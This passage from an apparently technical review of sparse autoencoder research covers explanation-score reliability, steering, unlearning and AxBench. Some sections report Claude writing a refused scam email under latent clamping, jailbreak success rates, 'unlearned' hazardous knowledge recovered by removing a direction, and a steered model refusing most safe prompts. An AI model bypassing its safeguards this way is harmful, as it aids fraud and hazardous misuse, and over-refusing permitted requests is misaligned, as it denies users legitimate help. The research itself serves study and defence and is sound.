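For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With $t = 1$ the new loss is about 3.7, and as $t$ grows it approaches 5, so training concentrates on the hardest example. Training with the new loss improved coverage of rare words and made explanations of the latents more accurate, which training on specialised text alone had not done. But the new loss needs more computation and can make training unstable.

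In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used SAEs specialised for medicine to test the October account of the error. They trained the SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. The linear error shrank, and the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. We would expect this if much of the linear error had come from missing medical features, and it's some of the best support for that interpretation.

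O'Neill and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their further conclusion, that a specialised SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for its subject. Reconstruction is easier on a narrow range of text, as the critic of Bloom's release had pointed out in February 2024, and the nonlinear error did not disappear. Someone also has to choose the subject first, so a specialised SAE is little help to a developer looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of.

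### Traces of training data in the residual

The unexplained part can also contain information that matters for privacy. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) examines whether SAEs preserve evidence that a particular document was used in fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, then trained a separate detector on each part to recognise documents from the fine-tuning data.

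In Pythia models, detectors did worse with the reconstruction than with the full activation, and the error contained much of the lost signal. Detectors did better with the error than with the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, covering six architecture families. Differences in document length, vocabulary or the size of the vectors did not explain the pattern.

This is a practical problem for methods that try to remove unwanted information by switching off latents. These methods change only the reconstruction, so if the error goes back into the model unchanged, so does any unwanted information it contains. The detectors show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to generate text. That distinction may not matter much for privacy, since an attacker who can read the activations only needs the information to be there.

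## Autumn 2024: how far automated explanation scores could be trusted

People can't read through millions of SAE latents, so researchers in 2024 relied on language models to explain what latents respond to and to grade those explanations. The grades were easy to misread. An explanation could score well even if it also described a lot of text the latent didn't respond to, and latents from an untrained transformer could score about as well as those from a trained one.

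### How the scoring works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2, and other researchers soon applied it to SAE latents. It has three steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages on which a unit fires most strongly. A language model reads these passages, with the strength at each token, and writes a short explanation.
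2. In a separate call, a language model sees only the explanation and some passages, and predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. Researchers call this simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in its GPT-2 model. The vast majority scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. The company also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, so it might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

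*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these explanations more strictly. It checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its explanation and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. SAE latents get much better scores than neurons, but the scoring method has the same weaknesses for both.

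### Explanations that cover too much

One neuron in the 2023 study fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score. Leo Gao found this neuron and was the first on the team to notice that explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues repeated the warning in OpenAI's SAE paper of June 2024, writing that the score depends too much on recall.

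An explanation's recall is the share of the unit's real firings that it predicts. Its precision is the share of its predicted firings that are real. Suppose a text contains "stop" 100 times, and a neuron fires on 10 of them, six after "don't" and four after "can't".

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Correlation on all the text | Correlation on the scoring passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 10% | 100% | 0.32 | 1.00 |
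| "Stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For yes-or-no predictions about a unit that rarely fires, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. The fourth column is calculated this way. On the full text, the narrow explanation is clearly better.

The last column reverses this order because of how researchers choose the scoring passages. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so they usually use a small mix of passages that make the unit fire strongly and random passages. The random passages seldom contain "stop". If none of them does, the 90 false predictions don't occur, and the broad explanation looks perfect.

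Gao and colleagues found that this failure gets worse as SAEs grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific. The explanation "places in San Francisco" would score well for a latent that represents just one neighbourhood of the city, since random passages rarely mention San Francisco. Larger SAEs get higher scores, but some of the improvement may come from this effect.

Measuring precision with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the team tried a simpler method called Neuron to Graph. It finds the shortest ending of a passage that still activates the latent, then checks which of the remaining tokens can be replaced with padding. This produces token patterns that a program can search for in any amount of text. One latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. Low scores are hard to interpret, though, because an abstract latent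 may have a clear meaning that no list of token patterns can express.

### EleutherAI's cheaper scores

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the whole procedure at EleutherAI. Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each and writes an explanation, at a cost of about $200 per million latents. The researchers argued that an explanation should mainly separate text on which the latent fires from text on which it doesn't, since most latents are silent almost all the time. They therefore replaced simulation with cheaper tests of that ability:

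| Score | What the scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the latent's strength on each token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages on which the latent fires | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones on which it fires | 0.69 | $676 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage's text with and without the explanation | 0.34 | Not given |
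| Embedding | Compares the explanation with passages as vectors | 0.32 | $50 |

The human ratings covered 81 latents. Raters judged how well an explanation described the text on which a latent fired, so they probably had little chance to notice when an explanation was too broad. A score's agreement with their ratings is therefore weak evidence that the score measures precision.

Detection and fuzzing include examples on which the explanation should not apply, but these are often too easy. For example, a random passage without the word "stop" does not help distinguish "stop" from "don't stop". EleutherAI had acknowledged this problem in a July 2024 post about an earlier version of the work. It suggested drawing counterexamples from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions, but had not yet accounted for similar latents that fire together.

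The team also asked a language model to write ten passages that fit an explanation, then checked whether the latent fired on them. For a significant fraction of explanations, it didn't. The model may have written poor passages, or the explanation may have left out necessary context.

Some latents are easier to explain by what they make the model write. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that promotes words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. They designed intervention scoring for such cases. It strengthens the latent while the model writes, and measures how much more likely the resulting text makes the explanation:

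$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})]$$

Here $z$ is the explanation, and a scoring model supplies the probabilities. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a latent that scores low on the usual tests isn't necessarily meaningless.

### What the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to

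An explanation can also be too narrow, especially if it is based only on the examples that activate the latent most strongly. A well-known case is the latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations on a scale from 0 to 3. A rating of 3 meant the label "cleanly identifies the activating text", and 0 meant the bridge was completely irrelevant to the passage. The strongest activations fitted the label very well. Weaker ones included responses to other bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, and many got low ratings.

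Robert AIZI pointed out in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that weak activations are by far the most common. By Anthropic's ratings, the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature was irrelevant to the bridge. AIZI estimated by eye from the published graph that the label fitted fewer than 10% of activations. Anthropic's displays made this hard to see because they sampled evenly across activation strengths, which gave the rare strong activations as much room as the common weak ones.

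AIZI argued that this makes latents less useful, for example as alarms. If a developer shuts a model down whenever its "code error" latent fires, there will be many false alarms. A higher threshold removes some of them but also misses real errors that activate the latent weakly.

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They considered very weak activations not especially meaningful, and argued that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. A commenter under AIZI's post made the same point and proposed weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a latent fires 100 times, eight times at strength 10 on text about the bridge and 92 times at strength 1 on other text:

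- Counting every activation equally, the label fits 8%.
- Weighting by strength, it fits 80 out of 172, or 47%.
- Weighting by squared strength, it fits 800 out of 892, or 90%.

Squared strength is a reasonable weight for reconstruction, because removing a latent that fires at strength $f$ adds roughly $f^2$ to the squared error. By that standard, the label describes most of what this latent does. But the reply doesn't help when a latent is used as an alarm, because a weak activation can still be a false alarm. The commenter also accepted that weak activations have some effect on the model, and that they leave gaps when researchers trace a computation through several latents.

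Hiding weak activations would make latents look cleaner. AIZI suggested ignoring activations below about half of a latent's maximum. Templeton and colleagues had found that setting weak activations to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. TopK SAEs do something similar during training, and Gao and colleagues found that token patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of latent firings in TopK SAEs as in ordinary SAEs.

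The EleutherAI work shows that this is a general problem with explanations. When Paulo and colleagues generated explanations only from the strongest examples, the descriptions were concise but failed on weaker activations. Sampling across the whole range worked better on average but sometimes gave descriptions too vague to be useful. Scoring the explanations only on the strongest examples would have hidden this difference.

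### Latents from random transformers

Even a correct explanation may describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. The paper appeared in January 2025 and later at the ICLR 2026 conference.

The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. They also used Pythia's saved weights from before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input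 vector each time.

For each SAE, the researchers explained 100 randomly chosen latents and calculated a fuzzing score, here the probability that the scoring model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, random transformers scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Detection scoring gave similar results.

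The control shows that the scoring method doesn't give high scores indiscriminately. A random transformer has explainable latents because it receives the same vector every time the word "stop" appears, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and "the word stop" is then a correct explanation, though it reveals nothing about what a model learns in training.

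The experiment therefore rules out using a high average score, by itself, as evidence that an SAE has found learned features. It doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly made no such claim. They found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

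Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to stay low. Entropy can't replace the explanation score, however, because the meaningless latents in the noise control also had high entropy.

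Tests with known answers separate trained from random models more clearly. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, SAEs on a random transformer reconstructed almost none of the board. A chess position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that represents only the latest move isn't enough to reconstruct it. Much ordinary text, by contrast, can be sorted into recognisable categories one word at a time.

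Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and used the same model both to write and to score the explanations. But Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem using a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B. When they fixed parts of their SAEs at or near random values, the SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting direction, which still lets a decoder direction of length one have a learned component of up to 0.6. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room to learn. Two of the three restricted designs also left the encoder unrestricted. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and an explanation score depends only on that, so it gives little information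 about whether the decoder directions are right.

### Weighting scores by how often latents fire

Averaging over latents creates another problem, because a latent that fires on every second token counts no more than one that fires once in a million. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised this in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, which also reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They recommended weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by $p_i$, the share of tokens on which it fires:

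$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The denominator of the weighted average is L0. The average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the latent activations across a body of text.

The argument used an imaginary SAE in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words, and the rest are uninterpretable but reconstruct the activation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 24,000 word-pair latents score 0.9 each, while 768 uninterpretable latents score 0 and fire on every token. The ordinary average is 0.87, which looks excellent. But at most one word-pair latent fires on any token, alongside all 768 uninterpretable ones, so the weighted average is about 0.001.

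Real SAEs are much less extreme, but the choice between ordinary and weighted averages still matters. Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs, each with about 131,000 latents, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern. The weighted averages fell for nearly all the SAEs as more latents fired per token, and latents that fired often scored lower than those that fired rarely.

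The researchers then tried to remove the most frequent latents. The usual L0 penalty is the same for two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens as for one that fires on 20% and another that never fires. They added a penalty on squared frequency, which is twice as large in the second case (0.2² = 0.04, versus 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02). This almost eliminated latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens, with only a small increase in reconstruction error, and it tended to raise the weighted score.

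They were not sure that this was an improvement. Some frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted, and GPT-2's information about token position shows that a model can need certain directions all the time. The penalty might also split one frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no clearer. If the rarer latents kept the same low score, the weighted average wouldn't change. But the flaws in a broad explanation are harder to detect when a latent is rare, so splitting could raise the scores without making the latents easier to understand.

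A latent for something rare and dangerous also barely affects the frequency-weighted average. A developer who cares about such a latent needs to know how reliable it is, and neither average measures this.

### Newer scores

Templeton and colleagues had found it hard to measure sensitivity, how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its label. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. AIZI suggested searching a large body of text for the bridge's name and plotting how strongly the latent fired at each occurrence. This search works for a name, but not for a concept such as deception.

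*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a more general test. A language model gets 15 passages that activate a latent and writes new ones like them. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. The language model gets only the examples, because adding a written explanation had made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. A badly worded explanation therefore can't lower the score, although the language model may still misidentify the pattern. Some latents that looked easy to interpret had low sensitivity, and absorption is one possible cause.

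Researchers still don't agree on what a score should measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares the measures used in studies of language and vision models, including recall, precision, F1 and several kinds of correlation. It also proposes a common framework with sanity checks for the measures. Bills and colleagues used ordinary correlation, while Anthropic's two main SAE papers used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activation strengths. The same score, such as 0.8, may therefore mean quite different things in different studies.

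## Autumn 2024: steering and unlearning with side effects

Explanation scores concern when a latent fires, but many hopes for SAEs depended on how a latent affects the model's output. A developer might turn up a latent for refusing dangerous requests, or turn down one for knowledge of bioweapons, and hope that the model's other behaviour stayed the same. In autumn 2024, several groups tested such changes with benchmarks instead of hand-picked examples. Adjusting the latents usually changed the intended behaviour, but it also changed unrelated behaviour and often made the model less capable.

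### Clamping, adding and contrasting prompts

To clamp a latent, a researcher replaces its strength at one layer with a chosen value $c$ while the model runs. If the rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, the new activation is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

A simpler method adds a fixed multiple of the latent's decoder direction, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$, regardless of how strongly the latent is already firing. In the French legal text from the invented example, the activation was (4, 3) and the French latent fired at 3.5. Clamping it to 10 adds 6.5 and gives (10.5, 3). On a token with no French, the same clamp adds the full 10. Clamping a latent on every token therefore makes the largest changes where the concept is absent.

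Researchers could already steer models without an SAE, using a steering vector made from contrasting prompts:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{prompts with the concept}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{prompts without it}]$$

Making a steering vector by contrasting two sets of prompts requires examples of the concept, and the vector also captures any other differences between the sets. An SAE doesn't need these examples, and its latents should ideally exclude those other differences, but someone still has to find the right latent.

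### An anger latent and a wedding vector

The first comparison of the two methods gave mixed results. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, part of Google DeepMind's April 2024 update, Conmy and Nanda looked at two steering vectors that earlier researchers had made for GPT-2 XL. One was the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm", which they added to prompts beginning "I think you're".

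Conmy and Nanda passed the "Anger" activation through an SAE with about 131,000 latents. The strongest latent on the last token clearly concerned anger, although it supplied only 16% of the total latent strength on that token. Adding this latent's direction alone produced more completions with angry words than adding the whole "Anger" vector, for the same increase in the model's loss on ordinary text. The word count was a crude measure, since it counted "idiot" but not "fool".

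The other vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Its SAE decomposition included latents for weddings, plurals, words ending in "-ly" and the spaces that padded the prompts to equal length. A vector built only from hand-picked, interpretable latents steered much worse than the original. It improved a lot when the researchers also subtracted some latents from the end of the negative prompt, though they weren't sure why. The original vector also improved when they removed the two directions for spaces.

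*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (November 2024) gives two reasons why SAE decompositions of steering vectors mislead. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it falls outside the range of inputs the SAE was trained on. It can also point meaningfully away from a latent's direction, which an SAE cannot represent because its latent activations are never negative.

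In May, Templeton and colleagues clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to several times their maximum natural strength. When they clamped a scam-email latent to ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. For a few concepts, the team also made contrast vectors from the same handful of examples used to find the latent. Most of these vectors failed to change Claude's behaviour as expected, even where clamping the latent worked.

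Latents do better in the comparison when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues claimed only this, and left open whether the advantage would matter in practice. It may not matter much, because a language model can easily write dozens of examples of most concepts.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (25 October 2024) measured the effects of steering instead of presenting striking examples. The team chose 29 latents related to social bias and politics from its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. It steered with each latent at nine strengths, from −20 to 20, and tested the model on general knowledge, medical questions, stereotypes and political opinions.

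For all 29 latents, steering between about −5 and 5 left the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fairly close to normal. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Within the usable range, some latents had the effects their labels suggested. Turning a latent for anti-abortion views up from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But the same latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while a latent about immigration raised it by only 4. A latent labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although it doesn't particularly fire on text about age.

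Two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, worked better and tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the stereotype test. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on that test.

These side effects may not come from flaws in the SAE. Opinions on abortion and immigration go together in the text that Claude learned from, so steering with a perfectly accurate latent for one might still affect the other. In a small preliminary test, steering with prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering with latents. The measurements were also noisy, because the team estimated each answer's probability from just ten samples. Still, the results cast doubt on whether a developer can predict from a latent's label what turning it up will do.

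### Making a model refuse

In November, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested a more practical application. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often.

To find a suitable latent, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents fired during its refusal. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped these one at a time, measured refusals on 250 test prompts, and chose the latent with the strongest and most consistent effect. The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering.

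| | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

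The latent made the model refuse more, but at the higher setting the model refused two-thirds of the safe prompts and lost more than half of its score in mathematics. The system prompt stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages, with almost no loss of general ability.

The steered model got more benchmark questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Refusals don't explain the lower scores, because the researchers found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question. Reconstruction error isn't the cause either, since they added the error back before passing the activation to the next layer.

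The problem also arose outside safety. Clamping a latent for Western philosophy could reduce the scores even more than clamping the refusal latent, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% but cut the mathematics score from 79% to 61%.

O'Brien and colleagues did not know why unrelated abilities suffered. One likely contributor is that they held the refusal latent at a high value all the time, even on arithmetic problems, where it would normally be inactive. They suggested steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as potentially harmful. This would protect ordinary use, but much of the safety benefit would then come from the classifier. Their SAE was also fairly small, with 24,576 latents, and a larger one might have had a more precise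 refusal latent.

### Detecting a concept and causing a behaviour

Researchers normally choose a latent by reading the text that activates it, and the encoder alone determines which text that is. Steering uses the latent's decoder direction, and its effect depends on how later layers process that direction.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) reports that one latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The latent fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next. Its direction seems to carry information about the current word, which later layers use to predict the next word. Another latent fires on "say" and makes the model more likely to produce text that activates a latent for "hello".

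The team found these cases with a general method for measuring what a steering vector does. They had the model write 896 short texts with the vector and compared them with texts written without it. Then they ran both sets through the model again, with no steering, and recorded how strongly each SAE latent fired on average. The difference is a list of effects:

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

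After collecting such lists for 50,000 vectors, they fitted a linear formula, $\hat{y} = vM + b$, that predicts the effects of a new vector $v$. To make the model write about London, they used the formula to look for a vector that should increase the London latent's activity in the resulting text and change little else. This vector can differ from the London latent's own decoder direction.

They compared this targeted method with ordinary latents and contrast vectors on nine topics. GPT-4o mini rated how well each text matched the topic and how coherent it was. The researchers multiplied the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and reported the best result over a range of steering strengths.

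| Topic | Contrast vector | SAE latent | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Ordinary latents beat contrast vectors on only two of the nine topics. For anger and weddings, the two methods ranked in the opposite order from what Conmy and Nanda had found in April. The two studies used different models, SAEs and scoring methods, so the reversal mainly suggests that one or two topics are too few to compare methods.

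The targeted vectors count in favour of SAEs, which proved more useful for measuring the effects of steering than for supplying the steering directions. However, the method can only target concepts that have an SAE latent. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the method still did best on average, but contrast vectors sometimes beat it.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. For the older model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

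Their first case study used a latent for evolution and natural selection and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero wherever it fired had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 99%. They then set the latent to negative values, which push the activation in the opposite direction. At around −20, the model gave the wrong answer, C, a probability above 99%, although one might expect it to be uncertain if the knowledge were gone.

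For a broader test on the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, they looked for latents that fired often on hazardous biology text but on less than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia articles. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 of these latents to negative values wherever they fired. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an established method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text.

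The SAE method and RMU could remove similar amounts of knowledge. For the same amount removed, the SAE method damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history more, but increased the loss on general web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would have to change a lot for the approach to succeed.

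In a control experiment, the researchers kept the biology latents as triggers but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This removed much less knowledge and did more damage in Gemma 2 2B, but in the older model it worked about as well as using the biology directions. Any large disturbance when the biology latents fired may therefore have been enough to remove the knowledge there.

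Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the intervention can recover the knowledge. RMU changes the weights but has a similar weakness, because other researchers had recovered much of the "unlearned" knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. The interpretability of SAEs was supposed to give them an advantage by showing that knowledge was gone and not merely hidden, but these experiments did not show this.

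The setup became one of the tests in SAEBench, as Smith and colleagues noted. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) followed up on the work and took a more favourable view of clamping.

### AxBench

Together, the autumn studies tested steering on only a few dozen concepts, and none compared latents with both prompting and fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made that comparison at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept supposedly had its own latent.

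Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scored 1.5, and a 0 on any rating made the overall score 0.

Prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept, averaged 0.89. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, averaged 0.62, and simple difference vectors made from 144 labelled examples averaged 0.24. SAE latents averaged 0.17. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.54. It learns one direction that is used both to detect and to produce the concept.

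SAEs scored higher than linear probe directions, which averaged 0.10, and difference vectors beat SAE latents on only 59% of concepts. But every method that acts on activations, except ReFT-r1, scored far below prompting the model.

To help the SAEs, the researchers also used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. Detection improved greatly, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Anthropic had warned in October that the contexts in which a latent fires need not match its effects, and this result supported the warning across hundreds of concepts.

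Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame. If Neuronpedia's label was wrong, the latent was used to produce a concept it did not represent, while the other methods learned the concept from examples written to fit the label.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They first listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. They then gave each latent two scores:

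- The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list.
- The output score measures whether strengthening the latent makes the model likely to write a token from the list. It takes a single run on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

If $r$ is the rank of the most favoured listed token among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $p$ is its probability after the intervention, the output score is approximately

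$$S_{\mathrm{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One early latent fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering hard with it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late latent for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

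Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, dropping latents with low output scores. The first five rows below are from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference vectors | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE latents | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
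| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The researchers described this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it came before any filtering. At layer 31, repeating the test without the filter raised the score from 0.14 to 0.39, and the filter added another 0.08. They suggested that different test instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher score on the repeated test. They did not repeat the test for the other methods, whose scores might also have risen.

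The filtered average also leaves out the concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include every concept. A developer who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts would need another method. In a separate test across all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Even so, the filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20, and removing the same number of latents at random in the separate test made no significant difference. Choosing latents by their effect clearly helps and takes little compute.

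### Steering in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and used labelled data both to select latents and to label them. Their latents scored close to LoRA on AxBench, which they called a partial rebuttal. But prompting had scored well above LoRA in the original benchmark, and a method that needs labelled data for each concept loses much of what made SAEs attractive. They also found that a low L0 might not be crucial for successful steering.

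Researchers were still studying how to choose latents in 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including the several latents that a concept may have split into.

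Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone how strongly a developer would have to steer each latent. The crowding of other decoder directions around a latent partly predicted this, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether a latent would steer the model at all, but not how much steering the responsive ones needed. The predictions were also weaker in deep layers. Side effects remain a separate research problem, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) focuses on predicting them before anyone intervenes.

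## December 2024: the case against sparsity and reconstruction as measures of quality

In December 2024, *SAEBench* introduced a test suite for SAEs. It listed nine recent designs, including gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and raised the question of how well any of these improvements worked. For most of them, the evidence had been a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. But an SAE can have a good trade-off and still split concepts arbitrarily, miss cases where a concept applies, or work badly for steering.

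### How researchers compared designs

Since letting more latents fire makes reconstruction easier, researchers trained several SAEs of each design at different sparsity settings and plotted reconstruction error, or loss recovered, against L0. A new design counted as an improvement if it had less error at every L0. Gao and colleagues presented TopK this way. With 32,768 latents, TopK beat ordinary ReLU SAEs and a variant called ProLU, and roughly matched gated SAEs.

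The SAEs also need the same number of latents. Gao and colleagues considered it unfair to compare errors across sizes, since picking one latent out of a million conveys more information than picking one out of a thousand. A larger SAE can therefore reach a lower error at the same L0 without having better latents.

### A perfect score with meaningless latents

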